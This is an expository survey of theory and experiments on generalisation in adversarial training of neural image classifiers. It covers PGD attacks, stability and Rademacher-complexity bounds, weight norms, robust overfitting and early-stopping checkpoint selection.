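# Generalisation bounds for adversarial training of neural networks and the role of early stopping

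## Adversarial training and the gap between training and test robustness

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its prediction. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training first alters each example, within limits, to raise the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. The resulting networks often withstand attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones, and this gap tends to widen as training continues. Theoretical work tries to bound the gap and determine how it depends on the length of training.

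An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can make one with little computation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient, and their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained a network of the same kind on such images, the figure fell to 17.9%. They chose the number of epochs (passes through the data) using the error on adversarial validation images, because the error on ordinary validation images had levelled off while the adversarial error was still changing.

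### The robust loss and its approximation

Write x for an input, y for its label, w for the weights and ℓ(w; x, y) for the ordinary loss. The permitted perturbation set B(x) contains every input that the attacker may put in place of x. Most of the theory takes it to be a ball of radius ε around x:

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

A value of ε means little unless the norm is also given. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 ball limits the length of the whole change, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate on a few. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.3 contains points at Euclidean distance 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the original image. Some results don't need a ball. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial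 Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Wang and Arora, allows any set, including a finite list of large transformations.

The robust loss is the largest loss over that set:

h(w; x, y) = max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(w; x′, y).

In adversarial training on n examples, we look for weights that minimise the average of h over those examples. Since h is itself a maximum over inputs, this is a min-max problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on this problem, partly because a small enough robust loss on an example guarantees that no permitted perturbation of that example can fool the classifier.

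For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. One step against an ℓ∞ attack is

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x′, y)) ).

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. Its sign at each pixel gives the direction that raises the loss. The step moves each pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Suppose a pixel started at 100 on the 0–255 scale, ε is 8, α is 2 and the pixel is now at 107. If its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps with these values of ε and α, starting from a random point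 in the ball. On MNIST they took forty steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. After the last step, the optimiser updates the weights as usual, using the gradient at the perturbed input.

Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst input gives a descent direction for the robust loss, but it requires a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser. The loss of a network with ReLU units is not continuously differentiable, because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and has a corner at zero, and PGD finds only an approximate maximiser. The robust training loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

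The other approximation is that PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, so gradient-based attacks probably miss little. Stronger attacks still lowered the measured accuracy, from 93.2% under forty steps with one start to 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts on MNIST, and from 50.0% under seven steps to 45.8% under twenty on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy measured with PGD therefore overestimates the true value by an unknown amount. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their theory by requiring only that the attack come within a fixed tolerance of the true maximum loss, and this tolerance appears in their bounds.

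### The gap, and what else goes into the test loss

Let R(w) be the population robust loss, the expected value of h on a new example, and let R̂(w) be the training robust loss, the average of h over the n training examples. If training returns the weights ŵ, the robust generalisation gap is

E[ R(ŵ) − R̂(ŵ) ],

with the expectation over the draw of the training set and over any randomness in training. The attacker is present in both terms. It is easy to confuse this gap with the drop from clean to robust accuracy, such as the drop from 87.3% to 45.8% for the CIFAR-10 network just mentioned, but both of those numbers come from test images. The robust generalisation gap compares attacked test images with attacked training images.

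A small gap is no achievement in itself. A classifier that gives every image the same label has almost none. The quantity one would like to control is the excess risk, R(ŵ) − R(w⋆), where w⋆ minimises the population robust loss. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, and Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, split it in the same way. With w̄ for the minimiser of the training robust loss,

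R(ŵ) − R(w⋆) = [R(ŵ) − R̂(ŵ)] + [R̂(ŵ) − R̂(w̄)] + [R̂(w̄) − R̂(w⋆)] + [R̂(w⋆) − R(w⋆)].

The third bracket is never positive, because w̄ minimises the training loss. The fourth is zero on average, because w⋆ does not depend on the training set. In expectation, the excess risk is therefore at most the sum of the generalisation error (the first bracket) and the optimisation error (the second).

More training normally reduces the optimisation error. If it also increases the generalisation error, the sum of the two reaches its minimum before training ends, which is a reason to stop early. The corresponding experimental finding is robust overfitting, which Xiao and colleagues describe as robust test accuracy starting to fall while robust training accuracy is still rising.

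### Conditions on the loss

Such bounds depend on how well behaved the loss is as a function of the weights. Four properties of the loss recur, and one-dimensional functions are enough to show how they differ.

- A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v. The absolute value |w| is 1-Lipschitz. The square w² is not Lipschitz on the whole line, since it gets steeper without limit.
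- It is β-smooth if its gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in weights: ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖. The square is smooth with β = 2, while |w| fails because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.
- It is convex if the straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Both |w| and w² qualify.
- It is ρ-weakly convex if f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w‖² is convex. The function cos w is not convex, but its second derivative never drops below −1, so it is weakly convex with ρ = 1.

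A theorem about the robust loss requires these properties of h, but we would rather assume them for the ordinary loss ℓ. We should therefore check which of them still hold after maximising over inputs.

If the loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz in the weights, so is the robust loss h, which is the loss at the worst permitted input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) give the argument in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. Let u and v be two weight vectors, and let x₁ be the worst permitted input for u. The attacker can also choose x₁ at v, so h(v) ≥ ℓ(v; x₁, y). Hence h(u) − h(v) ≤ ℓ(u; x₁, y) − ℓ(v; x₁, y) ≤ L‖u − v‖, and the same bound holds with u and v exchanged.

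The robust loss also inherits convexity from the ordinary loss, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The same holds for ρ-weak convexity, since adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² to each function inside the maximum makes it convex. Every β-smooth function is β-weakly convex, so if the ordinary loss is smooth, the robust loss is weakly convex but not necessarily smooth.

### Stability, and why it bounds the gap

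Algorithmic stability measures how much the result of training depends on any single example. Let A be a training algorithm, A(S) the weights it returns on the training set S, and z = (x, y) a labelled example. Two training sets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one example.

The algorithm has uniform stability γ if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every example z,

E[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z) ] ≤ γ,

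where the expectation covers only the randomness inside the algorithm. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, state the definition in this form for a general loss. Uniform argument stability moves the comparison from the loss to the weights: it is the largest distance ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ over all neighbours. If that distance is δ and the robust loss is L-Lipschitz, the uniform stability is at most Lδ. Most proofs about adversarial training bound δ first, because one can follow the distance between two sets of weights step by step through training.

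Two toy algorithms show how much stability can vary. The first takes numbers between 0 and 1 and returns their average. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n, so δ = 1/n, and for the loss |w − z| the uniform stability γ is also 1/n. The second memorises its training set and incurs loss 0 on those examples and loss 1 on everything else. Replacing a training example z raises the loss on z from 0 to 1, so γ = 1. The generalisation gap of this algorithm is also 1, provided new examples practically never repeat old ones. The link between uniform stability and the generalisation gap holds in general.

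The proof, which Hardt and colleagues adapt from earlier work on stability, takes a few lines. Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a training set and z′ a fresh example drawn from the same distribution. For each i, let Sᵢ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

The algorithm had no access to z′ when it produced A(S), so the expected population loss of A(S) equals E h(A(S); z′). Next consider the training loss on zᵢ. The example zᵢ stands to S exactly as z′ stands to Sᵢ, and since both come independently from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation. Therefore E h(A(S); zᵢ) = E h(A(Sᵢ); z′). Subtract, and average over i:

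E[ R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S)) ] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ h(A(S); z′) − h(A(Sᵢ); z′) ] ≤ γ.

Each term in the sum compares two neighbouring training sets on one example, so uniform stability bounds it above by γ. Exchanging the two sets gives the matching lower bound, −γ. The argument does not use the form of h, the size of the network or the shape of the perturbation set. The hard part is showing that adversarial training has a small γ.

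The result holds only in expectation, so the gap on a particular training set can be much larger than the bound. An expected gap of 0.05 could mean a gap of 0.05 on every training set, or a gap of 0.5 on one training set in ten and no gap on the rest. A high-probability bound, which holds for all but a small fraction of training sets, would be more useful to someone who trains once on one dataset. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) makes the same criticism of stability results for stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that uses one or a few examples at each step).

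Such bounds exist at a price. Xing and colleagues quote one for algorithms whose argument stability is at most δ: with probability at least 1 − p, the size of the gap is at most

c · ( δ · log n · log(n/p) + √(log(1/p)/n) ),

where c is a constant. With 50,000 training examples and p = 0.01, the two logarithms multiply δ by about 167, and the second term adds about 0.01 however stable the algorithm is. Zhang and colleagues mention that a high-probability version of their results is available and keep to expectations for simplicity, as much of this literature does.

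A more basic objection is that uniform stability takes the worst case over all neighbouring datasets, including ones that no realistic source of data would produce. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argues for a less restrictive notion because a bound that ignores the data distribution cannot reflect easy problems on which the gap closes faster. Although a small γ guarantees a small gap, a large γ does not show whether the gap on actual images is large.

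### A linear classifier whose robust loss has a kink

For a linear classifier, the robust loss has an exact formula, which shows that it is not smooth even when the standard loss is. Let y be +1 or −1, let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and use the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), which is convex and smooth in w. The attacker adds a vector d to x, with ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε.

The loss decreases as y⟨w, x + d⟩ increases, so the attacker does best to make y⟨w, d⟩ as small as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality y⟨w, d⟩ is never below −ε‖w‖, and the choice d = −εy w/‖w‖ attains that value. The maximum is therefore

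h(w; x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖)).

For other attacks, only the norm in the formula changes. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, replace ‖w‖ with the dual norm of w for every ℓp attack, and *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives the worst perturbation for an arbitrary norm. Against an ℓ∞ attack, the extra term is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be very large when there are many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens with 1.6% error, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use the formula inside a network by perturbing the input of its last layer, which is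 linear. For two-class problems, they can then compute exact gradients without any inner maximisation.

The trouble comes from ‖w‖, which has a corner at w = 0 just as |w| does. Along a unit vector u, the slope of h is ½(−y⟨u, x⟩ − ε) just before the origin and ½(−y⟨u, x⟩ + ε) just after it, so it jumps by ε in every direction u and for every example. With ε = 0 the two slopes agree.

Liu and colleagues draw the one-dimensional case with x = 1 and y = −1, for which the robust loss is log(1 + exp(w + ε|w|)). The slopes at zero are easy to work out:

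| ε | Slope just left of w = 0 | Slope just right of w = 0 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The jump occurs because the worst input changes abruptly when the weight changes sign. With ε = 0.6, the attacker moves the input from 1 to 1.6 if the weight is slightly positive and to 0.4 if it is slightly negative, so an arbitrarily small change in the weight can change the attacked input by 1.2. In the last row, the slope is negative to the left of w = 0 and positive to the right, so the minimum is now at w = 0, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, zero weights minimise the robust loss when ε is large enough.

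A single gradient step shows how a kink affects stability. Two copies of the one-dimensional classifier, with weights 0.01 and −0.01, each take a step of size 0.1 on this example. Under the ordinary loss, their gradients differ by about 0.005, and the distance between the weights shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0195. Under the robust loss with ε = 0.6, the gradients differ by about 0.6. The copy with the larger weight overshoots the other, and they finish about 0.04 apart, twice the original distance, although both trained on identical data. Over many steps, such separations can add up.

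This kink may be easy to avoid when training a linear classifier, because it occurs only at the origin, but such kinks are harder to avoid in networks. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the robust loss is not smooth wherever the worst input changes abruptly with the weights, which can happen away from the origin. Xing and colleagues describe a case that training itself leads to. Once a model fits a training example almost perfectly, the loss hardly varies with the input, so no direction of attack stands out and the computed perturbation becomes unstable from one update to the next.

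## Bounds from the size of the function class (2018 onwards)

The first generalisation bounds for the robust loss, proved from 2018 onwards, hold for every network in a class at once, whichever algorithm chose it. This property is called uniform convergence. Uniform stability, by contrast, bounds the gap for one training algorithm. For a single network fixed in advance, the average robust loss over n examples lies within about 1/√n of its expected value, like any average of n independent bounded quantities. This argument fails for a trained network, because training chooses the weights after seeing the examples and may choose weights whose training loss is low by luck. A bound on the largest gap in the class still applies to the trained network.

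Rademacher complexity measures how much room a class leaves for such luck. Give each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the weights in the class whose losses best match the signs:

Rad = E[ max over w in the class of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

A class with one member has complexity zero, since its losses cannot adapt to the signs. A class that can produce any pattern of losses 0 and 1 has complexity ½, because some member has loss 1 exactly where the sign is positive. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply a standard theorem to the robust loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p every w in the class satisfies

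R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + 2 Rad + 3√(log(2/p)/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples and p = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity. If the complexity is ½, the bound is above 1 and gives no information. Large networks can fit almost anything, so most papers in this area limit the norms of the weights.

### Linear classifiers and the input dimension

Against a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the score y⟨w, x⟩ by ε‖w‖₁, with ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights. The logistic loss changes no faster than the score, so it is enough to bound the complexity of the attacked scores. Multiplying these by the random signs and averaging gives

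⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁, with u = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ.

The maximum of this expression is at most the maximum of ⟨w, u⟩, which gives the ordinary complexity, plus the maximum of −εv‖w‖₁. That extra part is positive only when v is negative, and v is typically of size 1/√n. On average the attack therefore adds at most

ε · max‖w‖₁ / (2√n).

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, obtained this term independently of Yin and colleagues but drew a different conclusion from it. They treat the limit on ‖w‖₁ as a constant, so the attack adds only one more term of order 1/√n, and they conclude that its effect on generalisation is somewhat limited. Yin and colleagues also consider limits on other norms of w. If the Euclidean norm is at most W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and the added term grows with √d.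 Yin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to a constant factor, and show that the robust complexity is never below the ordinary one.

On MNIST, √d is 28, so with ε = 0.3 and W = 1 the attack adds at most 4.2/√n to the complexity. Without the attack, the complexity is at most the largest Euclidean length of an image divided by √n, or 10/√n if that length is 10. In that case, the attack raises the bound by 42%. The dimension matters more for sparse inputs, whose Euclidean length stays small as d grows.

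Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the result to all pairs of norms. If an ℓr norm limits the attack and an ℓp norm limits the weights, the dimension enters through the factor

max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

The factor is 1 when the attack and the weights both have Euclidean limits. Against an ℓ∞ attack, it is √d for weights with a Euclidean limit and 1 for weights with an ℓ1 limit. Part of the difference between the two attacks comes from measuring their radii in different norms. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.3 extends to a Euclidean distance of 8.4, and a Euclidean attack of that radius would add the same term. The smaller factor for ℓ1-limited weights suggests penalising ‖w‖₁ when defending against ℓ∞ attacks. Yin and colleagues found on MNIST that such a penalty could reduce the robust generalisation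 error.

### How much data robust learning needs

A large upper bound does not prove that robust learning is hard. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied this difficulty directly in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, using two spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, one for each class. As Yin and colleagues report the result, a constant number of examples is enough to classify new points correctly, but classifying them correctly under an ℓ∞ attack takes a number proportional to √d.

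A small example shows where the √d comes from. Let d = 10,000, let the two class means be the all +1 and all −1 vectors, and add noise of standard deviation 5 to each coordinate. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and takes the average as w. After one example, the score y⟨w, x⟩ of a new point averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare. An attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5‖w‖₁, which is about 20,000, and so defeats the classifier almost every time. Most of ‖w‖₁ comes from noise in the single training example, and averaging over more examples reduces this noise. The average score under attack becomes positive at five examples, and with ten the robust error is below 1%.

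Now let d = 160,000 and the noise be 10. One example is still enough without an attack, but with an attack it takes twenty examples for the average score to become positive. That is four times as many examples as before, for a dimension sixteen times as large.

Another line of work measures the size of a function class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. They remark that this result cannot explain why robust generalisation looks hard in experiments.

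Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but in some cases only by a learner that may return a predictor outside the class. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, note that the result allows any perturbation set, even an infinite one, and that the proof uses sample compression because uniform convergence fails. In sample compression, the learner rebuilds its predictor from a small part of the training set. Adversarial training always returns a member of its class, which is the chosen architecture with some weights, so for some classes and perturbation sets, minimising the robust training loss can fail however many examples there are. The theorem does not show that this happens for image classifiers trained against small ℓ∞ attacks.

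### From one hidden layer to deep networks

No simple formula gives the worst input for a network, so both groups working in 2018 replaced the robust loss with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh's replacement lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for every path through the network. Yin and colleagues use a convex relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. Each method gives an upper bound on the robust test loss in terms of the replacement loss on the training data. Neither bounds the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between the robust loss on test data and the robust loss on training data.

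Awasthi and colleagues bound the robust loss itself for networks with one hidden layer of m units. Their bound contains the factor 1 + √(d(m + 1) log 36), where d is the input dimension. For MNIST images and 100 hidden units, this factor is about 530, and offsetting it would take more than 250,000 times as many examples. They call the dependence on the number of units problematic.

Deep networks pose a further difficulty because the usual proofs proceed layer by layer and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed once the earlier layers are fixed. But under attack, the worst input depends on all the layers, including the later ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) avoid this difficulty in three steps in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*.

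1. They compare any two networks u and v at a single attacked input x̄, the worst input for whichever network has the larger robust loss. The argument that gave the robust loss its Lipschitz constant also shows that |h(u; x, y) − h(v; x, y)| ≤ |ℓ(u; x̄, y) − ℓ(v; x̄, y)|.
2. They lay a grid over the permitted weights of each layer and move a network onto the grid one layer at a time. Moving one layer by δ changes the output by at most δ times the largest attacked input times the norms of the other layers. A finite set of networks therefore approximates the whole class, even under attack.
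3. They count the grid points. A layer with m² weights and norm at most M needs at most (3M/δ)^(m²) of them. The complexity grows with the square root of the logarithm of this number, hence roughly in proportion to m.

For J layers of width at most m, with norms at most M₁, …, M_J and inputs of length at most B, the result is

Rad ≤ constant × (B + ε) · m · √(J log J) · M₁M₂⋯M_J / √n.

Each layer's norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. ℓ∞ attacks introduce a further factor of √d. Xiao and colleagues also construct a case in which the complexity is at least a constant times (B + ε)M₁⋯M_J/√n. The product of norms is therefore unavoidable for the class as a whole, but the factor m√(J log J) may come from the proof.

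In *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) derived high-probability bounds that depend on the complexity of both the function class and the set of perturbations, and applied them to deep networks. For smooth losses, they obtained what they believe are the first fast-rate bounds (bounds that can shrink faster than 1/√n) for adversarial deep learning.

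Adding noise to the trained weights w gives PAC-Bayesian bounds that depend on weight norms. These bounds apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution around w, and they grow with the divergence between this distribution and one fixed before training. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the fixed one is centred at zero, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2s²). The noise must also be small enough to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. The standard argument bounds the tolerable noise using each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Larger spectral norms require a smaller s, which makes the bound larger.

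Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) took this approach to adversarial training, as did Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. According to Yin and colleagues, Farnia, Zhang and Tse assume that the learner knows the attack algorithm, so their guarantee is weaker than one against every permitted perturbation.

### Do weight norms explain the gap?

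Xiao and colleagues tested the role of the norms on 88 trained networks from the VGG family of image classifiers. They divided the product of the layer norms by the margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores the next best, because rescaling a network changes its norms without changing its predictions. Adversarial training consistently gave larger values than ordinary training. The errors of a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 were:

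| Training | Test images | Training error | Test error | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The larger norms are consistent with the increase from 10 to 26 points, but they cannot explain the increase from 26 to 59, because those two figures come from the same network. Xiao and colleagues attribute this second increase to the other factors in the robust bound, which are larger than those in the ordinary bound. But with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, replacing B = 1 with B + ε raises the bound by only 3%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the factor m, which the lower bound does not require.

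The bounds also exceed 10⁹ for these networks, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. With the norms held fixed, reducing such a bound to 1 would take at least 10¹⁸ times as many examples. Xiao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the norms and improved generalisation. It also made the training data harder to fit, and training failed completely at a setting of 0.01.

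More recently, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Robustness* that norms were largely uninformative in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test accuracy instead correlated with what they call class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. This differs from algorithmic stability, which concerns changes to the training set.

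They prove that the complexity of a finite class falls as the smallest class stability among its members rises. It follows that when data are noisy, so that no classifier in the class is perfect, a classifier with p parameters that fits the data better than the best attainable error must have class stability at most of order √(p/(nd)). Keeping class stability from shrinking with dimension therefore takes about nd parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or roughly 150 million. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes that smooth functions of the input vary little around their mean and leaves the constants unspecified. The theorem also bounds the ordinary generalisation gap, not the robust one. Even so, it implies that robustness requires large networks, whereas in Xiao and colleagues' bound width only adds to the complexity.

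### Training time

None of these bounds contains the number of training steps T. For a fixed class, the bound is the same after ten epochs as after two hundred, even if the measured gap has doubled. Xiao and colleagues similarly object, in their 2024 paper on stable algorithms, that such bounds cannot distinguish one training algorithm from another.

One reply is to track the norms during training. In their work on Rademacher complexity, Xiao and colleagues set each limit M equal to the norm of the trained layer, and one could do the same at every checkpoint. Strictly, the limits must not depend on the data, but proving the bound for a series of limits at once (1, 2, 4 and so on) adds only a small logarithmic term. The tracked bound would be very sensitive to the norms. If every layer norm in a 19-layer network grew by 5%, the product would grow by a factor of 2.5.

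Tracking the norms during training shows how they grew but does not predict their growth. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, each gradient step of size η moves the weights by at most ηL, so their norm after T steps is at most ‖w₀‖ + ηLT, where w₀ is the starting point. Substituting this into the product of J layer norms gives a bound that grows like T^J, which is far too fast to suggest a stopping time for a deep network. Weight decay can also hold the norms steady late in training. The tracked bound would then change only if the margin changed, even while robust test accuracy was falling.

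## Robust overfitting and early stopping in experiments (2020 onwards)

Bounds on a whole function class do not account for training time, which in experiments can matter more than the choice of training method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this on four image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and introduced the term "robust overfitting". They trained networks adversarially until the training loss converged, and tracked the robust test error, the percentage of attacked test images that a network misclassifies.

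The main experiment by Rice and colleagues repeats Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10. It trains a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images. The learning rate (the step size η) starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The ℓ∞ attack takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and the ℓ2 attack takes ten steps of 15/255 within a radius of 128/255. Rice and colleagues used smaller 18-layer networks for the ℓ2 runs on CIFAR-10 and for two further datasets, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, they continued training two robust 50-layer networks that another group had published.

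| Dataset | Attack | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
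| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and the final figure averages the last five epochs. ImageNet shows the largest gap between the two, but its results are also the noisiest, with a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points in the final ℓ∞ error. Clean test error is a poor indicator of robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, it fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, while robust error rose by eight percentage points.

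The lowest robust test error on CIFAR-10 came shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, and most of the subsequent increase followed soon afterwards. This timing is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the generalisation gap grows with the total distance the weights can travel. An epoch has 391 steps, so the step sizes add up to 3,910 over the first hundred epochs and only about 195 over the next fifty. A bound proportional to that sum would rise by only 5% in the period when robust test error rises most.

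Rice and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate more smoothly, using many small steps, a linear decay, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rises and then falls. Robust overfitting appeared with every schedule, and the best checkpoint was always worse than with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, the error began to rise before any drop. They suggest that this starting rate was already below the one at which robust overfitting sets in.

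### Plain PGD training against newer methods

By 2020 several groups had reported improvements on plain PGD training. The best known was TRADES, a 2019 method that replaces the robust loss with

ℓ(w; x, y) + β · max over x′ in B(x) of KL( f(x′), f(x) ),

where f(x) is the vector of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) and β sets the balance. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the output under attack. Its inventors reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which the field took as a substantial advance.

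When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to convergence, the robust error under a 20-step attack reached 44.1% at its best and rose to 50.6% by the end. Plain PGD training on the same architecture reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint under the same attack. With their own slightly stronger attack, the figures were 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for plain training. The published TRADES code stops one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, so it already used early stopping. The gain credited to the TRADES loss came from this early stopping, because TRADES had been compared with a plain PGD network at the end of a full schedule.

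Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, disputed part of this. They trained more than 150 robust networks, all with early stopping, and tested them under AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which are considerably stronger than ordinary PGD. Plain training and TRADES had nearly the same robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack (53.87% and 53.85%), but TRADES did better under the stronger attacks (51.91%, against 50.80% for plain training). Ten repetitions of plain training varied by only 0.23 points, so the difference is probably real, and a 20-step attack could easily have missed it.

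Early stopping raised robust accuracy by eight percentage points in Rice and colleagues' experiments, while the TRADES loss raised it by about one point in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. Gowal and colleagues recovered most of that point with plain adversarial training by raising the training radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255. TRADES has still become the usual loss in high-scoring recipes. A stability bound for the robust loss h does not automatically apply to these recipes, because they minimise a different function.

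### Choosing the checkpoint

The best errors above were chosen by looking at the test set, so reporting them as final results would be misleading. Each measured error is partly due to chance, and the lowest of many tends to be below its true value. On 10,000 test images, an error rate near 47% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. If twenty equally good checkpoints had independent measurement errors, the lowest measured error rate would on average be 0.9 points below the true rate. Real checkpoints from one run misclassify many of the same images, so the bias should be smaller.

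Rice and colleagues tested early stopping by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set. They attacked these images during training, kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust validation error and only then looked at the test set. For an 18-layer network, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that the test set would have picked, so the procedure recovered nearly all the benefit of early stopping. A thousand images give a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a rise of eight points but too large to rank two checkpoints half a point apart, though choosing the worse of those two would add only half a point of error.

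Holding out 1,000 images for validation takes 2% of the training data, and attacking them adds little computation. Each attack step and each weight update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so an epoch of training on 49,000 images with a ten-step attack takes about 540,000 pairs of passes. Attacking the validation images takes another 10,000. Gowal and colleagues used a 40-step attack on 1,024 images, which would have added roughly 7% if they ran it once per epoch. Training also has to continue past the best checkpoint to identify it. In their set-up, a 28-layer network reached its peak after 75 minutes of a 90-minute run.

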